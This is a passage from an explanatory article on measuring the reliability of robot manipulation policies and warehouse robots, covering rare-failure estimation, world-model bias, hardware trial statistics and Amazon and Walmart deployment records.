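With 1,000 tests, importance sampling gives a much better estimate of the failure rate, but the upper bound it guarantees is much looser. This is partly because the formula for the bound is cautious. But any bound from this test would be fairly loose, because 499 successful picks outside the hidden-battery cases are still consistent with a 0.6% failure rate among such picks. The weighted bound becomes tighter than the unweighted one only at around 100,000 tests, which is practical in simulation but rarely on a physical robot.

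Dietrich and colleagues tried the method on two simulated systems. In one, a car-following case, the simplified model assumed the rear car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, as in an emergency stop, but the more realistic simulation allowed only 3. The failures lay in a thin strip at the edge of the supposedly safe set. They estimated the true failure rate at 0.845% from 100 million ordinary runs. The weighted bound approached this value at close to the predicted rate of 1/n, while the binomial bound approached it at close to 1/√n.

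The other system was a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to stay between two heights during a five-second flight. The true failure rate was about 1.37%. After a million runs, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound was 1.43%, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error. The gain is small because failures were common enough for ordinary testing to work well. The region the method learned also missed some failures, so Dietrich and colleagues drew only 15% of the tests from it.

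Like the bounds for ordinary rollouts, this one requires independent tests and an operating distribution that matches actual use. The tester must also be able to calculate how likely each condition is, both in use and in the test. DNV, the assurance company that took part in the work, adds in an accompanying article, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, that the simulator must be close enough to the real system. In the two case studies, Dietrich and colleagues chose simple distributions for convenience. For example, they treated every starting condition in the car-following set as equally likely, which would not be true in real traffic. The 0.845% figure is therefore correct for that distribution but is not an estimate of how often such cars would crash.

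The searches described earlier do not produce failure rates because that would require known probabilities for the conditions they test. Nobody has a probability distribution for the shapes of USB plugs or for barcodes lying on tables. A site could estimate one for simpler conditions, such as the camera's angle or the mix of items, by recording them.

### World models that under-predict failure

World models are attractive for running many tests because they need neither a physical robot nor a hand-built simulator. But the accuracy of both failure searches and estimates of failure rates depends on whether the model predicts failure when the robot would actually fail.

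Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested whether seven world models reproduce sharp changes in a policy's success rate. Using the RoboTwin simulator as the reference, they found 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. They measured these pairs again with new random seeds, then ran the same policies inside each world model. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the world model understated the change.

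One policy's success rate at picking up and adjusting a bottle fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle was rotated a further 20 degrees. Four of the world models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Even the best world model for each type of change correctly predicted the direction in which the success rate moved in only 69% of pairs for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. Repeating the test in RoboTwin itself gave the right direction at least 95% of the time.

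The figure of 400 out of 420 shows that world models miss sudden drops in performance, which are what a worst-condition test is meant to find. It does not prove that they overstate success in general, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs with large changes, and a model with purely random errors would also tend to understate those changes.

*World Models Dream of Success* provides more direct evidence of optimism. Its experiments altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by making the gripper let go too early, and replayed them in the simulator to see which failed. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, a released world model rated 79% of 484 confirmed failures as likely successes. It also rated 31% of confirmed successes as likely failures, so its ratings barely distinguished the two.

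Further training on confirmed failures and successes lowered the share of failures rated as successes to 30%, and to an average of 38% over four training runs. The share of successes rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. In tests on a physical arm, 33% of failures looked like successes after this training, compared with 90% after training on successes alone.

The direction of the error varies. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, the released model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated nearly all of the successes as failures. A model can have a low rate of false successes because it predicts failure for nearly everything.

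To see what such errors do to a failure rate, let a be the share of failures that a world model predicts as successes, and b the share of successes that it predicts as failures. If the true failure rate is q, the model will report

(1 − a)q + b(1 − q).

The next table applies the LIBERO-Goal error rates to two hypothetical conditions. This assumes that the error rates are the same in both, and that ordinary policy failures are as hard to predict as the altered demonstrations.

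| | Condition with 10% failures | Condition with 60% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rate reported by the released model | 30% | 25% |
| Rate reported after further training | 41% | 57% |

The released model ranks the worse condition as the better one. After further training, it ranks them correctly, but the first figure is four times too high. A tester who knew a and b exactly could solve the equation for q, but with the retrained model's error rates, this would roughly triple any sampling error in the result. The bottle example also suggests that a and b change sharply between conditions, in which case a single correction does not work.

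Running more rollouts in the world model does not reduce this kind of error. Suppose a model reproduces only one in five of the robot's failures and never raises a false alarm. Normally, 59 rollouts without a failure would limit the failure rate to 5%, but with this model the true rate could be as high as 25%. Importance sampling does not help either, because its weights correct for how often the tester tries each condition, not for wrong outcomes. In the battery example, the model would show about 50 failures where the robot would have 250, so the estimated failure rate would be 0.02% instead of the true 0.1%.

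Tail metrics that grade failures by severity have an additional problem, because severity depends on how the robot fails. In a task of sorting blocks by size, Zhang and colleagues found that one policy failed 66% of the time while grasping the small block and 16% of the time while placing a block. In one of the world models, these figures were 6% and 46%. If dropping a block is worse than missing a grasp, conditional value at risk estimated from that model could be badly wrong even if its overall success rate were correct. The world model that best tracked differences in success rate between policies, with a correlation of 0.60, had a correlation of only 0.05 for the stage at which they failed.

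## Trials on physical robots

Trials on physical robots expose policies to contact, delay and wear, which simulators reproduce only roughly. Gripper pads slip, gears have slack, and the arm moves slightly later than the camera image that prompted the movement. These small errors can decide whether a task succeeds. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) tested four policies on a two-armed robot. Two usually brought the gripper close to a sponge but missed the grasp by less than a centimetre.

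Policies sometimes succeed more often on hardware than in simulation. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) found this for every policy on two tasks, one of which was turning a mug the right way up. The simulator stopped each rollout at a time limit, but on hardware an operator decided when to stop. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real rollouts, the success rate was similar to the low rate in simulation, so the test procedure rather than the physics probably explains most of the gap on that task.

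*LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) gave the language model GPT-6 Astra matching tasks in simulation and on a real robot. The model's success rate fell in both settings as the tasks became harder. But each task had only three trials per setting, so a task with no successes could still have a true success rate of up to 63%.

### Ten to twenty rollouts per condition

Hardware trials are small because someone has to arrange the scene, watch for danger and judge the result. If a rollout and its reset take five minutes, 1,000 rollouts take about 83 hours of that person's time.

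Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested policies on real robots. The tests typically used 10 to 20 rollouts per condition. None of the papers reported confidence intervals or paired tests, which compare two policies under matching conditions. The paper on RT-2, an early VLA, reported about 6,000 rollouts in total, but only about 10 to 15 per task.

Some later papers use more rollouts or better controls. *F4R* (2026) has 20 trials per task, and its evaluator scored the videos without knowing which method produced them. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) uses 10 to 30 trials per task in one comparison and 60 to 120 in another. The first comparison pools 90 trials from six tasks into one success rate. Two folding tasks supply 50 of those trials, so they have more than half the weight in that rate.

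### Time-to-success curves

The success rate on a timed task depends on the time limit. With a limit of 30 seconds, a pick that takes 31 seconds counts the same as a battery lost on the floor. *PhAIL*, published in May 2026, avoids choosing a single limit by plotting

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

where T is the time from one successful placement to the next. The curve gives the share of picks that the robot completes within any time t. Hard failures never finish, so they have an infinite T, and the curve levels off below 100%.

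Unfinished attempts need separate treatment, because a rollout may end while the robot is still working. In a hypothetical set of five attempts, three succeed, after 10, 20 and 40 seconds. The fourth is unfinished when its rollout ends at 30 seconds, and the fifth fails because the item falls out of reach.

- At 10 seconds, one of five attempts succeeds, and the curve rises to 20%.
- At 20 seconds, one of the four remaining attempts succeeds. That is a quarter of the remaining 80%, so the curve rises to 40%.
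- At 30 seconds, one attempt drops out of the calculation, and the curve stays at 40%.
- At 40 seconds, one of the two remaining attempts succeeds. That is half of the remaining 60%, so the curve rises to 70% and stays there.

This calculation, called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, assumes that an interrupted attempt had the same prospects as others that had lasted as long. The assumption matters in *PhAIL*, where 64% to 89% of each policy's rollouts ran out of time. The estimator would overrate a policy that was stuck repeating a failed grasp when time ran out.

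Arkhangelskiy also calculates an average time, counting any attempt longer than 240 seconds as 240. In the example, the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.3 × 240 = 90 seconds. The 30% of attempts that never finish contribute 72 of those seconds, so the average depends heavily on hard failures and on the cap.

Some studies time only the successful rollouts, which can hide a large drop in success rate. In the trials by Zhang, Qi and Zheng, the policy ACT took an average of 13 seconds to clean a dish whether the dish and sponge were placed as in training or moved, but its success rate fell from 86% to 36% when they were moved.

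### Three leaders from the same rollouts

*PhAIL* tested four policies on a Franka arm: π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, SmolVLA and ACT, an imitation policy that takes no written instructions. All four were trained on the same 449 demonstrations with default settings, so careful tuning could change their ranking. The dataset has about 995 rollouts, including 396 in which a person steered the same arm remotely. Software chose the next policy at random, and the operator did not know which one was running. Arkhangelskiy works for Positronic Robotics, the company behind the benchmark, but has published the videos, sensor data and annotations.

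| Measure | GR00T | π0.5 | ACT | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks completed within 30 seconds | 51% | 47% | 44% | not given |
| Average time, capped at 240 seconds | 77.2 s | 77.7 s | 100.9 s | 165.8 s |
| Human-relative throughput | 13.3% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| Chance of beating the person | 9.5% | 10.0% | 13.4% | 2.7% |
| Rollouts with a safety stop | 4.2% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 18.6% |

Human-relative throughput is the person's capped average time divided by the policy's, calculated for each item type and then averaged. The person's capped average was 10.5 seconds, about a seventh of the best policies' time. The chance of beating the person is the probability that a randomly chosen pick by the policy is faster than a randomly chosen pick by the person.

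GR00T ranks first by success within 30 seconds, π0.5 by human-relative throughput, and ACT by the chance of beating the person. The order of GR00T and π0.5 is probably due to chance, because no test in the paper distinguished them. ACT's position reflects a real difference in its curve, since it completes more picks very quickly but the other two do better over the full four minutes. Only a policy's fastest picks can beat the person, so that measure favours ACT. ACT is faster than π0.5 in about 51% of direct pairings, which is no clear advantage.

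A buyer who values throughput would therefore choose a different policy from one who values the fastest picks. Neither throughput nor the speed of the fastest picks is a good guide to the slowest picks, where the policies fell furthest behind the person.

To test whether two policies differ, Arkhangelskiy uses a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that takes the largest vertical gap between their curves for each of the four item types and averages the gaps. Arkhangelskiy then pools the two policies' rollouts, redraws them at random into two groups many times, and checks how often chance produces an average gap as large. With 25 rollouts per policy and item type, the test detected the difference between GR00T and ACT at least 80% of the time. Tests on success within 30 or 60 seconds did not reach 80% even with 30 rollouts.

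These detection rates come from repeatedly resampling the same dataset, so chance differences in it may make the test look more sensitive than it would be on new rollouts. The paper's estimate of a thirtyfold reduction in rollouts is also generous, because it compares the number needed to detect the gaps in this dataset with the number a pass-or-fail test would need to detect a hypothetical five-percentage-point difference. The curve test can show that two policies differ, but not which is better.

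### Safety stops, dropped items and a moved camera

The safety-stop rates in the table correspond to 7 stops for GR00T, 7 for π0.5, 3 for ACT and 22 for SmolVLA. ACT's 3 stops in 151 rollouts are consistent with a true rate between 0.4% and 5.7%, so it may be no safer than GR00T or π0.5. An appendix gives different rates: 2.9% for GR00T, 4.5% for π0.5, 0% for ACT and 12.2% for SmolVLA. SmolVLA's rate is clearly the highest in both lists, but the order of the other three is uncertain.

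The count of safety stops also excludes items dropped beyond the robot's reach, the most common hard failure in the dataset. ACT had the fewest safety stops but lost the largest share of items, 5.7%, compared with 3.5% for GR00T. At a site where a person has to fetch each lost item, ACT could need more help than its intervention rate suggests.

Between rollouts, the operator sometimes moved the external camera and the destination bin from one side of the workspace to the other. When the two were on opposite sides, the source bin partly blocked the camera's view of the destination bin.

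| Policy | Completion, same side | Completion, opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 57.8% | 35.6% |
| π0.5 | 51.1% | 45.0% |
| ACT | 35.6% | 31.6% |
| SmolVLA | 12.1% | 9.5% |

GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points between the first arrangement and the second. With the arrangements weighted equally, GR00T averages 47% and π0.5 averages 48%, but GR00T is more than nine points behind in the worse arrangement. A tester who used only the first arrangement would have ranked GR00T first. The paper gives no confidence interval for the drop, which was measured over 69 rollouts in one arrangement and 59 in the other.

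Zhang, Qi and Zheng compared two policies that were nearly tied at cleaning a dish under training conditions, where ACT succeeded in 86% of rollouts and π0 in 87%. With objects in new positions, ACT succeeded 36% of the time and π0 85%. When the objects were also unfamiliar, the rates were 12% and 81%. Averaged over four tasks, ACT fell from 48% to 18% with moved objects and to 5.5% when they were also unfamiliar, while π0 fell from 72% to 67% and then 58.5%. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the paper states 50 trials per condition, which cannot produce an odd percentage such as 87%. However, rounding or a few missing trials would not explain a drop of 50 points.

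### Fifty blind rollouts per task

The Toyota team ran a more tightly controlled comparison. It compared large behaviour models, which are policies that learn many tasks before specialising in one, with policies trained from scratch on the tested task alone. The team trained the large behaviour models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and then trained them further on the tested task. The study includes 1,800 real rollouts, with 50 for each task, policy and condition.

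To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator ran every policy once from each starting arrangement, in random order, so any change in lighting during the day would affect all policies about equally. The evaluator did not know which policy was running. Before each rollout, the evaluator matched the scene to a reference picture laid over the live camera image.

Five of the real tasks were long and difficult, such as slicing an apple or fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. The evaluator answered yes-or-no questions about each step, and the task-completion score was the share of steps completed. Success rates distinguished the two kinds of policy on two of the five tasks, while task-completion scores did so on four. In each of these cases, the policy with broad training did better.

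The two policies also differed in their worst rollouts. On the apple and bicycle tasks, the policy with broad training always completed at least part of the task, while the one trained from scratch sometimes completed none of it. A developer can learn from this that the policies fail at different points, though the difference may matter little to a customer who wants a finished bicycle.

Broad training did not remove every concentrated failure. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the broadly trained policy stayed in its starting position in 89 of 200 rollouts. It did not do this when the team changed the test conditions. The policy did better overall on the simulated tasks, so an average over all of them would have hidden the problem.

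The study's absolute success rates are a poor guide to how reliable the policies would be in use, because the team made the tasks difficult. They aimed for success rates near 50%, where policies are easier to compare than near 0% or 100%.

### Stopping a comparison early

A fixed plan of 50 rollouts can waste time when one policy is obviously better. But if a tester runs an ordinary significance test after every rollout and stops at the first favourable result, false discoveries become more common. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows checking at any time and works on both pass-or-fail results and graded scores between 0 and 1.

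The test keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, with scores r₁ for the new policy and r₀ for the old one, it updates X by

X_new = X_old × (1 + c(r₁ − r₀)).

The factor c lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier results. If the new policy is no better on average, X is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the new policy is better.

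Suppose c stays at 0.5, the new policy always completes 80% of the steps, and the old one always completes 40%. X grows by a factor of 1.2 with each pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs. With pass-or-fail scoring, both policies fail every time, so X stays at 1 however long the test runs.

Snyder and colleagues applied the method to the five difficult tasks from the Toyota study, which had used 500 rollouts in total. With graded scores, their test separated the policies on four of the tasks and needed 286 rollouts. The best pass-or-fail test separated them on two and needed 376. Both totals include the full 100 rollouts for each undecided task. An older test for graded scores needed 260 rollouts on this data, though the new test needed fewer on average in repeated simulations.

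The test also ranked four policies from RoboArena, a benchmark of real rollouts contributed by many laboratories, using about 1,420 of roughly 2,560 rollouts. It separated the weakest policy from the others after fewer than 20 rollouts, while each of the other three needed about 400 to 500.

The guarantee requires independent rollouts from an unchanging distribution, so a camera that shifts halfway through the test would undermine it. The test also compares only average scores. A policy could score higher on average and still cause more damage in its worst rollouts, because partial credit usually measures progress through the task rather than damage.

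*RoboGrade* (2026) scores progress and harm separately. It collected about 2,300 videos of real robots from 23 sources and found that 58% of attempts succeeded, 33% included a harmful event and 32% included at least one retry. Several sources specialise in failures, so these percentages are not estimates of how often robots cause harm in ordinary use. But the results show that videos can supply the graded costs that value at risk and conditional value at risk require.

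### First attempts, retries and recovery

Papers differ in how they count retries. In *FAR* (2026), a rollout on a real arm counts as one success if the robot completes the task within three attempts. A policy that always succeeds on the first attempt and one that always needs three would both score 100%. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that control robots, distinguishes success without an error, success after repairing an error within the same attempt, success on a later attempt, and failure on every attempt.

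*HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports first-attempt success separately from success within three attempts. A humanoid robot had to move an object, such as a plug, from a deep bin to a neighbouring one. Each version of the policy π0 was tested on the same 20 starting arrangements.

| Training data | First attempt | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 35 real demonstrations | 70% | 70% |
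| The same, plus simulated recoveries from disturbances | 65% | 85% |
| The same, with realistic backgrounds in the simulation | 75% | 95% |

In 20 trials, the first version had one more success than the second on first attempts but three fewer when retries count, so neither ranking is secure. The first version's retries are stronger evidence. Six of its trials failed at the first attempt, and none succeeded later. If every retry had an independent 70% chance of success, the probability of that result would be less than one in a million. The failures must have depended on the starting arrangement or on where the first attempt left the plug, much as Robot B's failures depend on the item.

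In another test, a person suddenly moved the object while the robot was reaching for it. The policy trained on real demonstrations and simulated recoveries succeeded on the first attempt in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 5 for a version trained on real demonstrations and ordinary simulated data. Training on simulated recoveries seems to have helped with the same kind of disturbance on hardware, but the test does not show whether it would help with other kinds.

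A policy's recovery rate is the share of its errors that it recovers from. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* measured this rate on a low-cost arm, with 20 rollouts per policy and task. π0.5 recovered from 8 of 26 errors, Wall-X from 8 of 39, ACT from 2 of 31 and SmolVLA from 1 of 31. With so few errors, π0.5's true recovery rate could be between 14% and 52%. The policies also made different errors, so a policy may have a low rate because it got into harder situations, rather than because it is worse at recovering from them.

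Recovery also depended on the task. π0.5 recovered from 6 of 12 errors while packing snacks into a box, but from none of 8 while sorting blocks by colour. Its success rate was 95% at moving a pen and 10% at colour sorting, with an average of 56% over the four tasks. No policy succeeded at colour sorting more than 10% of the time, which the averages don't show.

Better recovery can raise the overall success rate. *FoRe* (2026) adds a separate system that uses force measurements to guide recovery from failed grasps. On a real arm with a suction gripper, it raised π0.5's average success rate from 48% to 70%, with 40 trials per task. On the longest tasks, the rate rose from 42.5% to 60%.

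### Too few rollouts for rare failures

Hardware trials can compare distributions of ordinary outcomes well, but they are too small to measure rare failures. Even if a policy succeeded in all 50 rollouts of a Toyota task, its true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 rollouts without a failure. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours for one policy under one set of conditions. A robot in daily production completes that many runs much sooner than a laboratory does.

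Tests that stop early need fewer rollouts to compare policies, but they leave even less evidence about rare failures. Snyder and colleagues needed only 12 rollouts per policy to find which was better at setting a breakfast table, which is far too few to show how often the better policy drops a plate.

Pooling rollouts from different tasks gives a larger total, but the average can again hide a task on which the robot often fails. Scoring errors also limit how accurately trials can measure rare failures. The Toyota team had other people check about 27% of its nearly 2,700 rollouts, including some from earlier versions of the tests. These checkers disagreed with the original record of success or failure in 2.3% of cases. If a robot truly fails once in 1,000 rollouts and scorers mistake 1% of its successes for failures, the recorded failure rate will be about 1.1%, and about ten out of eleven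 recorded failures will be scoring mistakes.

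## Records from working warehouses

A warehouse robot that handles 300 items an hour matches the 1,800 real rollouts of the Toyota study in six hours. It works with real stock and crowded shelves, and its failures have practical consequences. But the company that runs it decides which items it receives, which months to analyse and what to publish, and all of these choices affect the reported success rate.

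Amazon has published detailed records of two systems that work with fabric pods, tall sets of shelves that mobile robots carry to and from work stations. Each pod is divided into bins, with elastic bands across the front to keep items from falling out. Vulcan Pick takes ordered items out of the bins, and Stow puts new stock in. Both use neural networks to interpret camera images, but engineers designed most of the movements by hand. The records are therefore better evidence about how to measure reliability than about how brittle VLAs are.

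### From 6,561 requests to 4,690 items

*Vulcan Pick* (Park, Kulick and colleagues) describes a trial in one active warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025. To fill a request, one arm lifts the bin's elastic bands out of the way. Software then identifies the item, looks for a spot where a suction cup will hold, and plans a path out of the bin. A second arm pulls the item onto a conveyor.

The robot succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts to extract an item, but it did not attempt every request. The table covers January to March 2025.

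| Stage | Requests reaching it | Requests lost there |
|---|---|---|
| Start (system failures) | 6,561 | 41 |
| Planning how to open the bands | 6,520 | 24 |
| Opening the bands | 6,496 | 93 |
| Planning the pick | 6,403 | 1,246 |
| Extracting the item | 5,157 | 467 |
| Item on the conveyor | 4,690 | |

Only 71.5% of the assigned requests ended in a successful extraction. Two thirds of the failures happened while planning the pick, before the suction cup touched anything. In 8% of all requests, the software found no way to grasp the item without a collision, often because the item's narrow side faced the front. In another 7%, the item was under or behind others, and in 3% the software could not identify it confidently.

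Refusing a doubtful pick protects the item, but a mobile robot then has to take the pod to a station where a person makes the pick. Park and colleagues warn that these extra trips could cause congestion.

The news site BTW Media, which also calculates the 71.5%, argues that both rates are legitimate. An engineer improving the gripper needs the rate per attempt, while a manager deciding how many people to schedule needs the rate per request. The rate per attempt is easier to inflate. If the robot had refused 500 more requests, half of which it would otherwise have picked successfully, its rate per attempt would have risen to 95.3% and its rate per request would have fallen to 67.7%.

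Even the lower figure covers only part of the job, because another robot has to move the item from the conveyor to a container. The figures also exclude the first months of the trial, when the team was dealing with calibration errors, software faults and damaged suction cups. The station ran for about six hours each weekday and averaged roughly 17 requests an hour, so the trial provides little evidence of how the system would perform at full speed around the clock.

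### Requests that never reached the robot

Amazon's software checks recent photographs of the bin before assigning a request, and sends the request to the robot only if the item is identifiable, unobstructed, free to move out of the bin and suitable for suction. Before Amazon introduced this filter, pick planning failed for more than 60% of requests.

If the other stages had worked equally well without the filter, the robot would have extracted at most about 34% of the requests assigned to it, but its success rate per attempt would still have been 91%. That rate might have changed in practice, but the calculation shows how little it depends on the requests a robot rejects.

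The success rate can also be calculated over all customer requests, including those that the filter sends directly to people. Park and colleagues describe the system as handling up to 80% of requests. If the filter passed 80% of requests to the robot and 71.5% of those succeeded, the robot would extract 57% of everything customers ordered.

The filter sends items known to be difficult to a person, as recommended for Robot B in the opening example. This makes sense for the warehouse, but the results would not carry over to a site without such a filter. It also makes changes over time harder to interpret. Amazon plans to relax the filter as the system improves, so the success rate could fall while the robot takes over more of the work.

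In its announcement of Vulcan, Amazon states that its robots "play a role in completing 75% of customer orders". An order counts even if a robot only brought the shelf and a person did the picking and packing, so the figure can make automation look more complete than it is.

### Recovered picks and failed picks

The 90.9% success rate includes picks that went wrong at first and were then corrected. A camera on the arm tracks the items, and if the suction cup loses its grip, the software plans a new pick from the item's current position. Without these corrections, 4,447 of the 5,157 attempts, or 86%, would have succeeded. The corrections saved 243 of the other 710, or 34%.

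Park and colleagues sort the remaining failures into categories whose counts add up to 472, five more than the number of failed attempts in their main table.

| Failure | Number | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Target item not extracted | 308 | The request goes to a person |
| More than one item extracted | 121 | The extra items have to go back to their bins |
| Item dropped outside the conveyor | 20 | The item may break on the floor |
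| Wrong item extracted | 16 | The item has to go back, and the order is still unfilled |
| Item damaged | 7 | The item may be unsellable |

About 6% of attempts left the item in its bin, and about 3% caused some other problem. Seven of the 5,157 attempts caused damage, which is too few to estimate the damage rate precisely, even in a trial of this size. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.28%.

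The team improved the system by repeatedly fixing its most common failure. They expect this to become less efficient as the causes of the remaining failures become more varied and specialised. They are exploring learned policies as an alternative to the hand-designed movements, and early versions performed as well in tests on real robots. But engineers can often repair a hand-designed movement directly, whereas they have to retrain a learned policy on the failure without degrading what it already does well.

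### One hundred thousand attempts to stow an item

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) analyses a much larger record, the latest 100,000 attempts by a system that had performed more than 500,000 stows in a large warehouse. Human annotators checked every outcome. They counted an attempt as unproductive if the robot could not fit the item in but kept hold of it, and as a defect if an item fell, was damaged or ended up in a position that needed correcting.

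The robot either inserts an item into free space or first pushes other items aside with a thin metal plank. The second method is much less reliable.

| Outcome | Into free space | After pushing items aside | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.7% | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| Unproductive | 5.7% | 23.7% | 9.3% |
| Defect | 3.6% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Share of attempts | 80% | 20% | 100% |

A fifth of the attempts produced two fifths of the defects. The overall rate also depends on how full the shelves are, because the planning software uses free space when it finds any. If half of the attempts required pushing items aside and each method stayed as reliable, the success rate would fall to 79% and the defect rate would rise to 6.6%.

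The elastic bands, which can catch an item and fling it back out of the bin, were an even clearer source of trouble. They were not fully out of the way in 4.8% of attempts, and only 60% of those attempts succeeded, compared with about 87% of the rest. Attempts with bands in the way accounted for 19% of all dropped items, which implies a drop rate of about 15%, compared with 3% otherwise.

The software often detected the obstruction but continued anyway, because the robot had already spent most of the time an attempt takes and trying to insert the item took only one to four more seconds. The robot dropped about one item for every four it stowed this way. Hudson and colleagues write that this behaviour has to change as the system expands, and they are developing a model to decide when to abort.

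Some kinds of item also caused particular problems:

- Soft or very thin items gave the force sensors little to detect. In one case, a toy in a plastic bag bent downwards and slid out along the edge of the bin.
- Books caught on neighbouring items, which folded their pages back. Damage to books during insertion made up 14% of all damage cases.
- Light boxes could collapse because the gripper used the same force of 80 newtons on everything. Crushed boxes made up 10% of damage cases.

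The robots never received liquids or items that were already damaged. A person first checked each item and placed it on a conveyor, with one person supplying three robots. In March 2025 the robots' average speed was 224 items an hour, close to the 243 achieved by people on the same floor, but the robots' figure does not include the time of the person who supplied them.

### Defects in a 20-hour day

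Amazon designed the system to stow 300 items an hour and to run for more than 20 hours a day. At that rate, one robot would stow 6,000 items in 20 hours, which would take about 6,990 attempts at the published success rate.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Number in 20 hours | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.86% | 6,000 | |
| Unproductive | 9.31% | 651 | Lost time |
| Item dropped | 3.77% | 263 | A person has to deal with it |
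| Other defect | 0.82% | 57 | Possible trouble when the pod moves |
| Item damaged | 0.24% | 17 | A person has to deal with it, and the item may be lost |

That is nearly 340 defects a day, or one every three and a half minutes. If each took a person two minutes to fix, a day's defects would take more than 11 hours of work. Thirty robots with the same defect rate would produce about 10,000 defects a day. For each robot to have only one defect a day, its defect rate would need to be about 0.015%, more than 300 times lower.

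Some defects also affect other robots. An item hanging out of its bin may fall while a mobile robot carries the pod. BTW Media describes a 2019 project by MIT and Amazon Robotics about the floors where these robots travel. When an item falls or a robot breaks down, staff may have to close a much larger area before they can enter safely. The closure can block busy routes and leave work stations idle, so one fallen item can delay many orders.

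A person who stows 243 items an hour will also drop or damage some of them. To decide whether a 4.83% defect rate is acceptable, a warehouse would need to know how often this happens with the same items on the same shelves.

### A planner that counts items per hour

Stow's software has up to 32 waiting items and 52 bins to choose from. In a newer version, it selects the combination with the highest expected number of items stowed per hour. If the robot has stowed N items in time T, the expected rate after the next attempt is

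p × (N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N/(T + t₀),

where p is the chance of success, t₁ is the predicted time for a success and t₀ is the predicted time for a failure. In an experiment at one robot station, this raised the stowing rate by about 7% compared with the earlier software, which ranked methods by their past success. The 100,000 attempts came from the earlier version.

The formula treats all failures alike and counts only the time they take. By that measure, dropping an item can look better than keeping hold of it. When the robot inserted items into free space, attempts that ended in a defect, such as a drop, took 10.2 seconds on average, while unproductive attempts took 18.2 seconds. The longer time includes returning the item so that the robot can try again later, whereas a person has to clear up after a drop.

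The software also has separate safety rules, such as keeping heavy items off high shelves. But a planner could increase both the number of items per hour and the number of drops, and the average rate would show only the improvement. Hudson and colleagues conclude that expanding the system will require "a disproportionate focus on reducing defects", because unproductive attempts only waste time.

### What very large counts can measure

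Warehouses can record enough attempts to settle comparisons that laboratory tests cannot. Amazon's robot Robin picks packages from a pile and places them on mobile robots. According to BTW Media, Amazon researchers compared six ways of choosing where to grip a package, with about 1.16 million picks for each. The best learned method succeeded 93.73% of the time, compared with 92.28% for a simple rule that favoured the centre of the package. With that many picks, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. A laboratory would need nearly 5,000 rollouts of each method for an 80% chance of detecting it.

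Robin's published success rates also vary by sample. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) reports 94.4% for about 60,000 picks near the centre of the package, while BTW Media cites 98% overall for more than 200 million packages. None of these rates is directly comparable with Vulcan Pick's 90.9%, because Robin's researchers count a failure to find a feasible plan as a failed pick.

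A total is much less informative when it is reported without the number of failures. Suppose a company announces that its robots have unloaded 50 million boxes from trucks. That would show that customers use the robots on a large scale, but the total is consistent with the robots needing help once in every 1,000 boxes (50,000 interventions) or once in every 100,000 (500 interventions).

Counting failures also requires detecting them reliably. BTW Media reports that a detector Amazon researchers tested on ARMBench, a public set of warehouse picking data, found 34% of cases in which a robot picked up several items, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 picks with Vulcan Pick's rate of multiple extractions, such a detector would catch 8 of 23 cases and raise about 49 false alarms. The detector is a research baseline, not the software that Amazon's robots use, but its errors show why the human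 checks in the Vulcan Pick and Stow studies matter.

Abandoned systems are less likely to have a long public record. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a multi-armed robot for same-day orders, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, according to BTW Media. An average over systems with published results would therefore tend to overstate how well warehouse robots work.

### Dog food and cardboard boxes at Walmart

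News reports have a different bias, because problems make better stories than routine operation. *For Walmart, Replacing Humans With Robots Is a Multibillion-Dollar Struggle* (Nassauer, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026) describes the company's attempt to automate most of its roughly 200 US supply-chain buildings. Walmart's head of US supply-chain operations called the current stage "peak complexity". The automated systems cannot take Walmart's usual cardboard boxes, which are too large, or some bulky products, such as big bags of dog food. The small robots that carry goods inside the systems break down too often.

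The dog food is like Robot B's difficult item because the system can never take it. The breakdowns are harder to assess because "too often" could mean once a week or once an hour, which would have very different consequences.

Human work may also move from handling goods to looking after machines. Tangermann (2026), in *Walmart Running Into Trouble as Its Super-Expensive Robots Can't Handle the Realities*, reports the *Journal*'s finding that engineers at the automated warehouses cost Walmart more than the unskilled workers there. A count of items that no worker touched would not include this cost. Tangermann also notes that the grocery chain Kroger wrote off $2.6 billion after an investment in automated order fulfilment did not pay off.

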